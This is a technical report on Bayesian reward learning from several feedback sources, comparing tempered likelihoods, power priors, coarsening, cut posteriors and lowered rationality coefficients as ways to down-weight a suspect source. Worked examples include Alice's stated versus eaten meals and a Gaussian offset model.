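# Down-weighting an untrusted feedback source in reward learning with tempered likelihoods and cut posteriors

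## Learning a reward from two sources when one is suspect

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their behaviour and judgements. It learns a reward function, which gives each course of action a number, higher for better ones, and then acts to increase that number. Designers use this approach when a good reward function is too hard to write by hand, as for a household robot or a car in city traffic. People can provide evidence by demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts at it, correcting an attempt partway through or switching the machine off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of feedback.

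Combining several kinds of feedback can answer questions about the reward that no single kind can answer. But the learner (the program that infers the reward) needs a separate model of how a person produces each kind, and there may be reason to doubt one of those models. Bayesian statistics has two main ways to limit a doubtful source. Tempering raises the source's likelihood to a power below one, so that its evidence counts for less. Cutting stops the source from informing the reward at all. Semi-modular inference allows intermediate levels of influence between a cut and ordinary Bayesian inference, which counts every source in full.

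### One reward, many kinds of evidence

A common simplification makes the reward linear in features. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and let f(ξ) be a list of numbers that describe it. The reward is then

r(ξ) = w · f(ξ),

where w holds one weight per feature and is all that the learner has to find. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice. The features are the price in dollars and the duration in hours. With w = (−1, −9) an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, and the assistant books the shortest flight on offer. With w = (−9, −1) it books the cheapest.

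To learn w from what people do, the learner needs a formula for how likely a person with reward w is to do it. The standard choice is the noisy-choice or Boltzmann model. The person picks an option c from a set C with probability

P(c | w) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from a modest assumption: the person comes within some margin of the best reward on average, and the model assumes nothing else about the choices. A wider margin means a lower β.

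With two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · [f(A) − f(B)])).

If option A is better than option B by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time.

Much feedback does not look like a choice. Jeon and colleagues fit it to the same formula by specifying the options the person could have taken and a grounding function that translates each option into robot behaviour.

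| Feedback | Options open to the person | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The preferred trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The one performed |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Staying put for the remaining time, or carrying on |
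| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

Each row yields a likelihood, the probability of the observed feedback as a function of w. The modeller has some freedom in how to write it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat a demonstration as a sequence of separate action choices, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects the outcome. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fit six types of feedback into the scheme, including numerical ratings and descriptions of features. This freedom can also introduce errors. Jeon and colleagues warn that the modeller may misspecify a set of options that nobody observes, which makes the inferred reward less accurate.

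### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose the learner has n observations Z from a trusted source and m observations Y from a suspect one. The suspect source may have parameters of its own, θ, such as an unknown β. If the observations are independent given the reward and θ, Bayes' rule multiplies everything together:

p(w, θ | Z, Y) ∝ p(w, θ) · p(Z | w) · p(Y | w, θ).

The left side is the full posterior, and the first factor on the right is the prior, the learner's belief before any feedback. Jeon and colleagues write the same product with a separate β for each piece of feedback.

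The product of likelihoods contains no hand-set weights, which its users count as a strength. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural-network version for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals, in which the amount of data and the assumed noise determine each type's influence. It compares this joint inference with the simpler practice of training one reward model per type and averaging the results. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible, joint inference scored 100 in one small grid world and averaging scored 55. In earlier work by Metz and colleagues, averaging matched the best single type in one simulated locomotion task but did no better than the average single type in another. There is therefore a good case for multiplying the likelihoods without down-weighting any of them when they are right.

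### What happens when a likelihood is wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the data. By this definition, almost every model of human behaviour is misspecified. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, therefore call a model misspecified only if the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. Under their definition, a slightly inaccurate model can still be acceptable if its errors don't matter for its intended use.

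Bayes' rule still returns a posterior when the model is misspecified. To see where that posterior settles, consider only the suspect source and ignore θ. Let P₀ be the true distribution of one observation and P(w) the distribution that the model assigns to it under reward w. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P₀, P(w)) is the average, over data from P₀, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The posterior settles around the pseudo-true value w†, the w that minimizes this divergence. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, calls w† the "best" parameter and notes that it can differ from the parameter the analyst cares about.

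Compare w† with any rival w after m observations. Apart from the prior, the logarithm of the posterior odds between them is approximately

m × [KL(P₀, P(w)) − KL(P₀, P(w†))].

The bracket is positive, so the odds in favour of w† grow exponentially with m. If the bracket is only 0.05, the odds are about 150 to 1 after 100 observations and beyond 10²¹ to 1 after 1,000. The misfit of w† affects these odds only through its difference from the misfit of the alternative, so a model that fits badly everywhere, but slightly less badly at w†, yields the same certainty as a model that fits well. The posterior compares candidate rewards only with each other and has no option for "none of these", so more data make it narrower even around a wrong reward.

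Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), showing that under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates near the points allowed by the prior that are closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their *The Bernstein-Von Mises theorem under misspecification* shows that a 95% Bayesian interval from a misspecified model need not contain the pseudo-true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval can be too narrow or, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows, too wide, depending on the true distribution. In either case it shrinks towards w† as data accumulate, so if w† is not the person's true reward, the interval will exclude the true reward once there is enough data.

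In reward learning, a learner that assumes too high a β overrates the person's reliability and can nearly rule out the true reward after a few ordinary mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person's choice is worse than the best one by some gap in true reward, the model's probability for that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap). For a gap of one unit, this bound is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5.

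### Two sources that disagree

Krasheninnikov and colleagues open with a second story about Alice, which this report uses as its example from here on. Alice says that she wants avocado toast, but she usually eats cake. A learner may become sure that she prefers toast if it uses her words, or equally sure that she prefers cake if it uses her meals. In this report's version, the trusted data Z are her stated comparisons and the suspect data Y are her meals. The meals are suspect because they may reflect temptation as well as what she wants, and the noisy-choice model doesn't account for temptation.

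A reward that favours cake can reproduce the proportion of cake days exactly, so the model would pass a check of its fit to the meals alone. The problem arises when the learner uses a single w to explain both meals and statements. If β is positive for both, no single reward can produce statements that mostly favour toast and meals that are mostly cake. The joint model is therefore misspecified, even though each half fits its own data.

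How the full posterior combines conflicting sources depends on the shape of their likelihoods. With plenty of data, each likelihood is often close to a bell curve. If one peaks at −2 and the other at +2 along some direction of w, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, their product is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The product is narrower than either likelihood, even though its centre is four standard deviations from each source's estimate. Its width would be the same if the two peaks coincided, so the reported uncertainty does not reflect the conflict.

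Such a compromise can lead to an action that neither source recommends. In the flight example, the options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice has said that she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she prefers cheap ones. If the posterior is concentrated halfway between the two rewards, at w = (−5, −5), the learner selects the five-hour flight for $2. That might suit her, but a learner this certain has no reason to ask. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a belief spread over all the intermediate trade-offs so that the assistant will check with Alice before booking.

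Combining likelihoods over a few distinct candidates can go wrong in a different way. Suppose three candidate rewards have equal prior probability. The first source gives them likelihoods of 0.95, 0.001 and 0.05, and the second gives 0.001, 0.95 and 0.05. The products are 0.00095, 0.00095 and 0.0025. After rescaling to sum to one, the third candidate holds 57% of the posterior, though both sources rated it far below their top candidate. It wins because each source gave it a likelihood of 0.05 but gave the other source's top candidate only 0.001. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that, more generally, when every reward is very unlikely under at least one source, the product is tiny everywhere and normalising it is likely to return "garbage". Their remedy is to retreat to a broader distribution over rewards.

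The compromise in the full posterior also moves towards whichever source has more observations or a higher assumed β, and neither quantity measures trustworthiness. Alice eats every day but rarely states her preferences, so without down-weighting, the posterior will drift towards a reward that favours cake.

In simulated grid worlds, Baur and colleagues made one of four types of feedback noisier or worse calibrated than the learner assumed, then combined all four at full weight. The resulting behaviour kept at least 90% of its normal score when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were. The learner had seen just one demonstration, but 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. A demonstration contributes a factor for every action along its path, which probably explains part of its influence. Good sources can therefore make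 up for a bad one, but not reliably, and the number of observations is a poor guide to which source will dominate. These corruptions were also mostly noise, which partly averages out, whereas a steady bias like Alice's does not.

### Which source deserves trust

The data can show that two sources conflict, but not which one is wrong, because the product of their likelihoods is the same whichever source is labelled suspect. Tempering and cutting therefore both start from an assumption about which source is suspect.

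Researchers disagree about which source to distrust. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine, which counts against learning from what Alice does. The economic model in *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) allows for bias in what people say, because it links their reports about hypothetical choices to their later choices only through traits that underlie both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not choose between the sources. Alice may have praised toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and give in to cake in weak moments. Trusting her words over her meals assumes the second explanation, and discards the better evidence if the first is true.

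### How far these methods have reached reward learning

Cut and semi-modular posteriors come from applied statistics, where analysts often combine a model they trust with one they do not. *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors* (2022) lists uses of cut models in studies of the Covid epidemic, ancient farming, drug response and air pollution. Carmona and Nicholls set out the semi-modular posterior, the intermediate form, in *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020). Research on these methods continues. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends semi-modular inference to models of dependence between variables, and *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) protects the trusted parts of a mixture model from the suspect parts.

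Repeated searches of arXiv and the web up to December 2026 found no published reward learner that uses a cut or semi-modular posterior by name. Any account of how the two behave on rewards, including this one, is therefore derived from their statistical definitions, with w as the shared parameter. Tempering has been used in a related way. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a system that holds a belief over several candidate reward models and can flatten it into a tempered posterior, but the flattening applies to the whole update rather than to one suspect source of feedback.

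The closest common practice in reward learning is to adjust β. Ghosal and colleagues ask a person for feedback on a few tasks whose reward is already known, fit a separate β to each type of feedback, and use those values when they learn the unknown reward. If no good estimate of β is available, they advise erring on the low side.

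## Raising the suspect source's likelihood to a power

To temper the suspect source, the learner keeps its model as it is and raises its likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1, before multiplying everything together:

p_η(w | Z, Y) ∝ p(w) · p(Z | w) · p(Y | w)^η.

Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior or a power posterior. At η = 1 it is the full posterior, and at η = 0 the suspect data have no effect on the reward. If the suspect source has its own parameters θ, *Semi-Modular Inference* includes them in the tempered likelihood, p(Y | w, θ)^η, and gives them a joint prior with w. The formulas below omit θ.

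Suppose Alice is three times as likely to eat cake under a reward that favours cake as under one that favours toast. At full weight, one meal of cake triples the odds of the cake reward. At η = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3^0.1, or about 1.12, so Alice would have to eat cake ten times to triple them. Giving the meals a tenth of the weight has the same effect as observing a tenth as many meals in the same proportions.

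### Deriving the power from a loss

Bayes' rule does not include the exponent η. A likelihood comes from a probability distribution over possible data, and p(Y | w)^η generally does not, because its values over all possible data sets no longer add up to one. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, instead justify such updates by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision and looking for the distribution over w with the lowest total loss.

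Let ℓ(w) be the loss that measures how badly reward w fits the data, and let ν be any distribution over w. The total loss of ν is

L(ν) = E_ν[ℓ(w)] + KL(ν, p),

where E_ν is the average over ν and p is the prior. The average loss is low when ν favours rewards that fit the data, and the divergence is low when ν stays close to the prior. The divergence is itself an average of logarithms, so the two terms combine:

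L(ν) = E_ν[log ν(w) − log(p(w) · exp(−ℓ(w)))].

Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between ν and the distribution proportional to p(w) · exp(−ℓ(w)). A divergence is smallest when its two distributions agree, so the best choice is

ν(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(−ℓ(w)).

This rule is generalized Bayes. With the loss −log p(Z | w) − log p(Y | w), it gives the full posterior. Multiplying the second term by η gives the tempered posterior.

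Bissiri and colleagues prove that the penalty for moving away from the prior must be the Kullback-Leibler divergence if updating on two batches of data in turn is to give the same answer as updating on both at once.

The derivation doesn't determine η. An ordinary probability model fixes the scale of the log-likelihood at one, but *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) treats the scale of a loss-based update as part of specifying the decision. A tempered posterior therefore depends on the designer's judgement that the suspect model deserves less weight, and isn't a belief that follows from that model alone.

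### The power prior for old trial data

Medical statisticians use the same formula when a new clinical trial follows an older one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, raise the likelihood of the historical data to a power between 0 and 1, multiply it by an initial prior, and use the result, which they call the power prior, as the prior for the new trial. If there are several old trials, each can have its own power. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, including an old trial of n₀ patients with power η is roughly equivalent to adding η × n₀ patients to the new trial.

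Ibrahim and Chen tried the method on a trial of the drug AZT in 183 people with hereditary clotting disorders, using an earlier AZT trial with 823 participants as historical data. They treated the weight as unknown and compared several priors for it. Under the prior least favourable to the earlier trial, the weight averaged 0.02, or about 16 extra patients. The treatment coefficient, where a negative value favours the drug, was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. Under the prior most favourable to the earlier trial, the weight averaged 0.53, or about 436 extra patients, and the coefficient was −0.36, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.01. Ibrahim and Chen found the intervals fairly stable under moderate changes to the prior. But only the most favourable prior gave an interval that excluded zero, so the apparent benefit of the drug depended on the weight.

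An old trial can be misleading even when its model is sound. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) gives the example of one trial in adults and another in children, who may respond differently to the treatment. Alice's meals may raise the same problem, since the noisy-choice model can fit them well with the wrong w.

### One source and two sources

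The effect of η depends on whether there is a second source. Suppose first that the learner has only the suspect data. With many observations, the logarithm of the tempered likelihood is approximately −η · m · KL_Y(w) plus a constant, where KL_Y(w) is the suspect model's divergence from the truth under reward w. Multiplying KL_Y(w) by an η below 1 flattens it but leaves its minimum at the pseudo-true value w†. At η = 1/4, the posterior has the same centre as at η = 1 but is about twice as wide. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) cites an earlier proof of this pattern for any fixed power.

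McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) varied the power from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000 simulated data sets and found that, except in small samples, it also made almost no difference to how well the model predicted new data. They prove that this holds for misspecified models as well, as long as the posterior narrows to a point. At any fixed η, a learner that sees only Alice's meals will therefore conclude that she prefers cake, though it will take longer if η is low.

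With two sources, η also moves the centre. The logarithm of the tempered posterior is then approximately

−[n · KL_Z(w) + η · m · KL_Y(w)],

plus the logarithm of the prior and a constant. The posterior peaks near the w that minimizes the sum in brackets. This is a compromise between the two sources, and its position depends on the ratio ηm/n. Lowering η moves it towards the reward that best fits the trusted data.

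To put numbers on Alice's case, suppose that she has made 20 stated choices between toast and cake and chose toast in 16. In a year of 365 recorded meals she ate toast 73 times. If β is 1 for both sources and the prior is flat, the posterior peaks where the model's probability of choosing toast equals the weighted share of toast:

(16 + 73η) / (20 + 365η).

At full weight this is 23%, so the learner serves cake. At η = 0.05 it is 51%, just enough for the learner to serve toast. After a second year in which Alice keeps the same habits and says nothing new, the 730 meals bring the share down to 41%, and the learner switches to cake. The highest η that still leads to toast is 0.055 after one year and 0.0055 after ten.

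A fixed η therefore does not guarantee lasting protection. If m grows while n stays the same, the posterior concentrates at the suspect source's pseudo-true value, however small η is. If m and n grow in proportion, the posterior concentrates at a compromise between the two sources. As trusted data accumulate, the suspect source's influence vanishes only if ηm/n tends to zero.

That condition is not enough where the trusted source is uninformative. Suppose all of Alice's stated choices were between dishes at the same price. Those choices carry no information about how much she minds spending money, so KL_Z(w) is constant along that direction of w. For any η above zero, the price weight then depends only on the meals and the prior. As with a single source, tempering widens the belief about that weight but leaves it centred on the value inferred from the meals. Designers often add a second source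 because the trusted one has gaps like this.

### The best weight in a Gaussian example

A simpler model lets us calculate the best η exactly. Let w be a single reward weight whose true value is 0. Each of n = 25 trusted observations equals w plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Each of m = 50 suspect observations equals w plus a constant offset d = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1. The learner's model of the suspect source omits the offset, and the prior is flat. These observations stand in for real choices, and the two have similar likelihoods when data are plentiful.

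The precision of a source is its number of observations divided by their variance. This is 25/4 = 6.25 for the trusted source and 50 for the suspect one. If z̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two data sets, the tempered posterior is a bell curve with precision 6.25 + 50η and mean

(6.25 z̄ + 50η ȳ) / (6.25 + 50η).

Only random noise separates z̄ from the true value, and its expected squared error is 4/25 = 0.16. The expected squared error of ȳ is σ²/m + d² = 0.02 + 1 = 1.02, nearly all of it from the offset. The two errors are independent, so the mean squared error of the posterior mean is

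(6.25² × 0.16 + (50η)² × 1.02) / (6.25 + 50η)².

| η | Posterior mean, on average | Posterior variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1/51 | 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.089 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.659 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.808 |

Even a weight of 0.1 gives a larger error than ignoring the suspect source. Including the source reduces the error only if its weight is below about 0.047.

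The posterior variance is the learner's estimate of its squared error. The actual squared error is about 45 times that estimate at full weight and matches it at η = 1/51.

The best weight follows from a standard rule for averaging two independent estimates, at least one of which is right on average. The error is smallest when each estimate's share is proportional to the inverse of its own expected squared error. The suspect average should therefore count with precision 1/(σ²/m + d²). Tempering gives it precision ηm/σ². Setting these equal and solving for η gives

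η* = σ² / (σ² + m · d²).

In the example this is 1/(1 + 50) = 1/51. As the suspect source supplies more observations, η* falls almost in proportion to 1/m, so the source's total precision levels off and never exceeds 1/d², the precision of a single observation with variance d².

With 5,000 suspect observations instead of 50, the recalculated weight is 1/5001 and the mean squared error is still 0.138. Keeping the old weight of 1/51 raises the error to 0.88.

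With an offset of 1, the best weight reduces the mean squared error by only 14% compared with ignoring the suspect source, because the offset is large next to the trusted source's standard error of 0.4. At d = 0.1, the best weight is 2/3 and the error is 0.0253, against 0.0257 at full weight and 0.16 with no suspect data. Including the suspect source at full weight gives a lower error than using the trusted data alone as long as the offset is below about 0.42. Tempering therefore improves little on full weight when the offset is very small, and it amounts to dropping the source when the offset is very large.

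Discarding suspect data is a poor substitute for tempering it. Since 50 observations at weight 1/51 are about as precise as one at full weight, a designer might instead keep one at random and give it full weight. But a single observation is noisier than the average of 50, so the mean squared error would be 0.157, most of the way back to 0.16. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, proves a similar result for prediction in a wider class of models.

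Reznik also derives a general formula for the best power when the aim is to predict new data and the score is the logarithm of the predicted probability. With k parameters and a divergence D between the distributions behind the old and the new data, the best power on m old observations is

η* = k / (k + 2mD).

In the Gaussian example, k = 1 and D = d²/(2σ²) = 0.5, so the formula again gives 1/51, even though Reznik's criterion is prediction rather than squared error. The old data never count for more than k/(2D) observations. If people chose option A 30% of the time in an old data set and 50% of the time in a new one, this limit is about six answers. Reznik calculated the exact losses for 1,000 old answers and 4,096 new ones. The best power was 0.0054, which gave an expected excess loss of 3.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with 67.4 at full weight.

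Both formulas require the size of the mismatch, which a designer seldom knows, but a rough estimate is often good enough. In the Gaussian example, doubling the best weight raises the mean squared error from 0.138 to 0.151, and halving it raises the error to 0.143. Setting the weight too low is safer than setting it too high, because the error then never exceeds the 0.16 obtained from the trusted data alone.

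### The same weight from a random offset

The formula for η* also has an ordinary Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that the learner includes the offset in its model as an unknown number b, with a bell-curve prior centred on 0 and a variance of d². Given w and b, the suspect average ȳ is normal with mean w + b and variance σ²/m. Averaging over b leaves the mean at w and adds the two variances:

ȳ | w ~ N(w, σ²/m + d²).

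As a function of w, this likelihood has precision 1/(σ²/m + d²), the same as the tempered likelihood at η*. In this model, tempering at the best weight therefore gives the same posterior for w as assuming that the suspect source has a constant offset b of typical size d and unknown sign. The learner gains so little from more suspect data because every observation contains the same b, so averaging removes the noise but not the offset.

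Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, prove a similar result for clinical trials. In their model, the old and new trials have separate effects, both drawn from a bell curve with variance τ². The difference between the two effects has variance 2τ², and substituting this for d² in the formula for η* gives the matching power. They consider it desirable that the weight falls as the old trial grows, since historical data should not dominate merely because there are more of them.

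The match is harder when w has several components. Chen and Ibrahim show that one power can reproduce the random-offset model only if the spread of the likely differences has the same shape as the old data's sampling uncertainty, so the differences must be largest in the directions where the old data are least informative. For models other than the normal one, the result is a large-sample approximation. It covers logistic regression, so it should also apply to the Bradley-Terry model, which is a logistic regression on feature differences.

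We have little reason to expect this shape in reward learning. Temptation may distort Alice's apparent taste for sugar but not her sensitivity to price. Suppose her meals carry equally precise information about both, equivalent to 50 observations each. The condition would then require offsets of the same typical size in both weights. A power of 1/51 suits the sugar weight, but it also reduces the sound evidence on price from 50 observations to about one, while a power that suits the price weight lets the full distortion of the sugar weight through.

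### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, arrive at a power of the same form without specifying an offset. They condition on the event that the model generated data close to the observed data, whereas ordinary Bayes' rule conditions on the model having generated exactly those data. In Alice's case, the noisy-choice model describes an imagined ideal record of the meals she would have chosen without temptation, and the observed meals are a distorted version of that record.

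The observed proportions count as close to the ideal ones if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is below some radius R. R is unknown, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The probability that R exceeds a given divergence D is then exp(−αD). The likelihood of a reward w is the average of this probability over all the ideal records that the model could generate under w.

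This average reflects two kinds of spread. The ideal record varies by chance, with a variance proportional to 1/m, and the distortion adds a variance proportional to 1/α. The sum 1/m + 1/α takes the place of 1/m, which is the same as replacing m observations with αm/(α + m). The coarsened posterior is therefore approximately a power posterior with

η = α / (α + m).

The argument is sound for data with finitely many possible values, such as choices from a menu. Miller and Dunson offer it as a heuristic for other data.

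The number α limits how many observations the source can count for. When m is much smaller than α, the power is close to 1 and the method hardly differs from ordinary Bayes. When m is much larger, the source counts for about α observations. In Miller and Dunson's interpretation, the posterior does not rule out any parameter value whose model could plausibly have produced α observations drawn from the true distribution. A designer can therefore choose α by asking how many observations it would take to reveal the model's error.

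They illustrate this with a test of whether a success rate is exactly one half. To tolerate distortions of about ε = 0.02 in the observed rate, they set α = 1/(2ε²) = 1,250. When the observations came from a process with a rate of 0.51, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected one half, while the coarsened one favoured it at every sample size. When the rate was 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejected one half given enough data.

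Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for η* by d² gives the same form, with α = σ²/d². In the Gaussian example, α is 1. For a success rate near one half, σ² is 1/4, so an offset of 0.02 gives α = 625, half of Miller and Dunson's figure. Theirs is larger because they set the average radius equal to the mismatch, and the radius is only an upper limit on the distortion. The difference matters little because a rough estimate of the best weight is enough.

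Suppose the designer thinks that temptation shifts Alice's share of toast days by about 20 percentage points. Miller and Dunson's rule then gives α = 12.5. The power is 0.033 after one year and 0.0034 after ten, but the weighted share of toast is 57% at both points, so the learner continues to serve toast. The share is stable only if α stays fixed as meals accumulate. *Bayesian inference for generalized linear models via quasi-posteriors* (2023) reports that Miller and Dunson also suggest setting α equal to the number of observations. The power is then 1/2 for any amount of data, and the learner serves Alice cake.

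Coarsening needs no explicit offset, but it assumes something similar about the shape of the error. A small divergence allows large shifts in the directions of w that the data inform least, and only small shifts elsewhere. Chen and Ibrahim's condition for a single power has the same shape, so coarsening can't protect the sugar weight while keeping the evidence on price.

Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the posterior can be wider than necessary if the model is better than expected. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Lai and colleagues (2026) report that coarsening was robust in many experiments but failed in some simple ones, and note that it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

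A power that depends on m also conflicts with the batch rule behind generalized Bayes. Each new meal lowers the weight on all the earlier ones, so the learner can't update its current belief about w by multiplying in a fixed factor for each meal. It has to keep the untempered log-likelihood of all the meals and apply the new power to the total. In the Gaussian case, a learner that models the offset b explicitly avoids this problem. It can keep a joint belief about w and b, update it with every observation at full weight, and average over b when it needs the reward.

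## Lowering assumed rationality is not the same as tempering

Reward learners usually discount a doubtful source by lowering its β, the rationality coefficient in the noisy-choice model. This assumes that the person chooses more randomly. Tempering instead raises the likelihood to a power below one, which reduces how far each answer moves the belief without changing how random the person's choices are assumed to be. Both methods make a surprising answer count less against a candidate reward, but they give different posteriors, and lowering β can even increase the suspect source's effect on the learned reward.

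### One comparison under both discounts

Suppose β = 1 and a candidate reward function scores option A two units higher than option B. The discounts change the likelihood of each answer as follows.

| Treatment | Person picks A | Person picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Power η = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| β halved to 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

As usual with a power, the values in the second row do not add up to 1. The ratio between the answers is the same in the last two rows, at about 2.7. What differs is a factor that multiplies both answers:

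P_β(c | w)^η = S(w) · P_ηβ(c | w), where S(w) = Σ P_β(c′ | w)^η.

The subscript is the assumed β, and the sum runs over all the options. For two options and η = 0.5, S(w) is 1.41 when the options are equally good, 1.28 at a gap of two units, and close to 1 when the gap is very large. S(w) depends on the reward, so it affects the posterior. Compared with lowering β, tempering favours rewards that give the options similar values.

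The discounts also differ in how much information each answer gives about the size of the gap. This is usually measured by the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is β²/4 for two equally good options. Tempering multiplies that curvature by η, while replacing β with ηβ multiplies it by η². At η = 0.1, a hundred such comparisons count as ten under tempering but as only one under the lower β. For very unequal options, lowering β leaves more curvature than tempering does. At a gap of 6 and η = 0.5, it leaves nine times as much, because a person who chooses more randomly still makes some mistakes on easy questions, and those mistakes give information about the gap.

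### A lower β changes the units of reward

Only the product of β and w affects the choice probabilities. If someone picks A over B 88% of the time, fitting with β = 1 gives a reward gap of 2, and fitting with β = 0.5 gives a gap of 4. In general, if the data were generated at β, fitting with ηβ multiplies the fitted reward by 1/η.

With one source and a flat prior, lowering β only scales up every reward in the posterior by the same factor, so the learner ranks behaviours as it would at full weight and with the same confidence. Tempering lowers that confidence without inflating the reward. A lower β discounts the source if something limits the size of w, such as a prior that favours small rewards or a constraint that w has length one.

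The inflation matters when a second source of feedback is interpreted on the same reward scale. Suppose a unit of sweetness is worth one dollar to Alice, only her stated choices reveal how much she minds spending money, and only her meals reveal how much she likes sweetness. Suppose also that neither source is distorted and the true β is 1 for both. If a cautious designer lowers the assumed β for the meals to 0.1, the learner infers a sweetness weight ten times too large and will spend up to ten dollars of Alice's money on a unit of sweetness. Tempering the meals' likelihood at 0.1 instead keeps the estimated exchange rate centred on one dollar but makes the learner less certain of it.

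The same thing happens when the sources disagree. Let g be the reward of toast minus the reward of cake. As before, Alice chose toast in 16 of 20 stated choices but ate it on only a fifth of days.

| Treatment of the meals | Best-fitting g after 1 year | Best-fitting g after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | −1.20 | −1.37 |
| Power η = 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.05 |
| β lowered to 0.05 | 0.10 | −18.1 |

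Both discounts always agree on which dish is better, because at g = 0 the meals pull on the estimate equally hard under either one, but they disagree about the margin. After ten years, the learner with the lower β puts cake 18 units ahead, 13 times the margin at full weight, because someone as random as it assumes Alice is would eat cake 80% of the time only if cake were far better than toast. If w also contains a price weight, the learner will let Alice pay almost anything for cake.

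Raising the likelihood to a power η does not correct the estimate when the person is noisier than the model assumes. If the true β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, the fitted reward gap is half the true one at any η. A designer can therefore use both, setting β to match the noise and η to reflect any remaining doubt about the model.

### Fitting β to a person

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much the assumed β matters. In their simulations, a person moved through a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward assigned a number to each colour. The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards, all of length one, so a lower β could not inflate the result. It calibrated β by finding the value that best explained five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the average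 of the posterior.

Ghosal and colleagues ran this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. When the person was more reliable than a β of 1 implies, the default did little harm. Underestimating β increased the squared error of the inferred reward, but not the regret. This is partly because averaging rewards of length one over a broad belief gives a shorter vector, and shortening a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

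They explain the asymmetry with three propositions. First, if the person always picks the best option, the true reward has the highest likelihood at every β, though other rewards may tie with it. Second, the learner's confidence increases with β. Third, if the person picks a worse option, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. A high β is therefore dangerous when the person makes mistakes, while a low β does little harm even when they make none.

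The proof of the second proposition covers only the extremes. At β = 0 the learner keeps its prior, and as β grows without limit it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as β rises. Suppose there are two equally probable candidate rewards, one that puts A ahead of B by one unit and another that puts A ahead by three. After the person picks A, the three-unit candidate has a probability of 57% at β = 1 but only 50.2% at β = 5, because at β = 5 the choice is almost certain under both candidates.

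### When too little weight is safer than too much

The three propositions also hold for η, and the first two become stronger. Raising the likelihood to a positive power η never changes which reward has the highest likelihood, even if the person makes mistakes. With a flat prior over a finite set of candidates, confidence never falls as η rises. Mistakes also do more harm when η is high.

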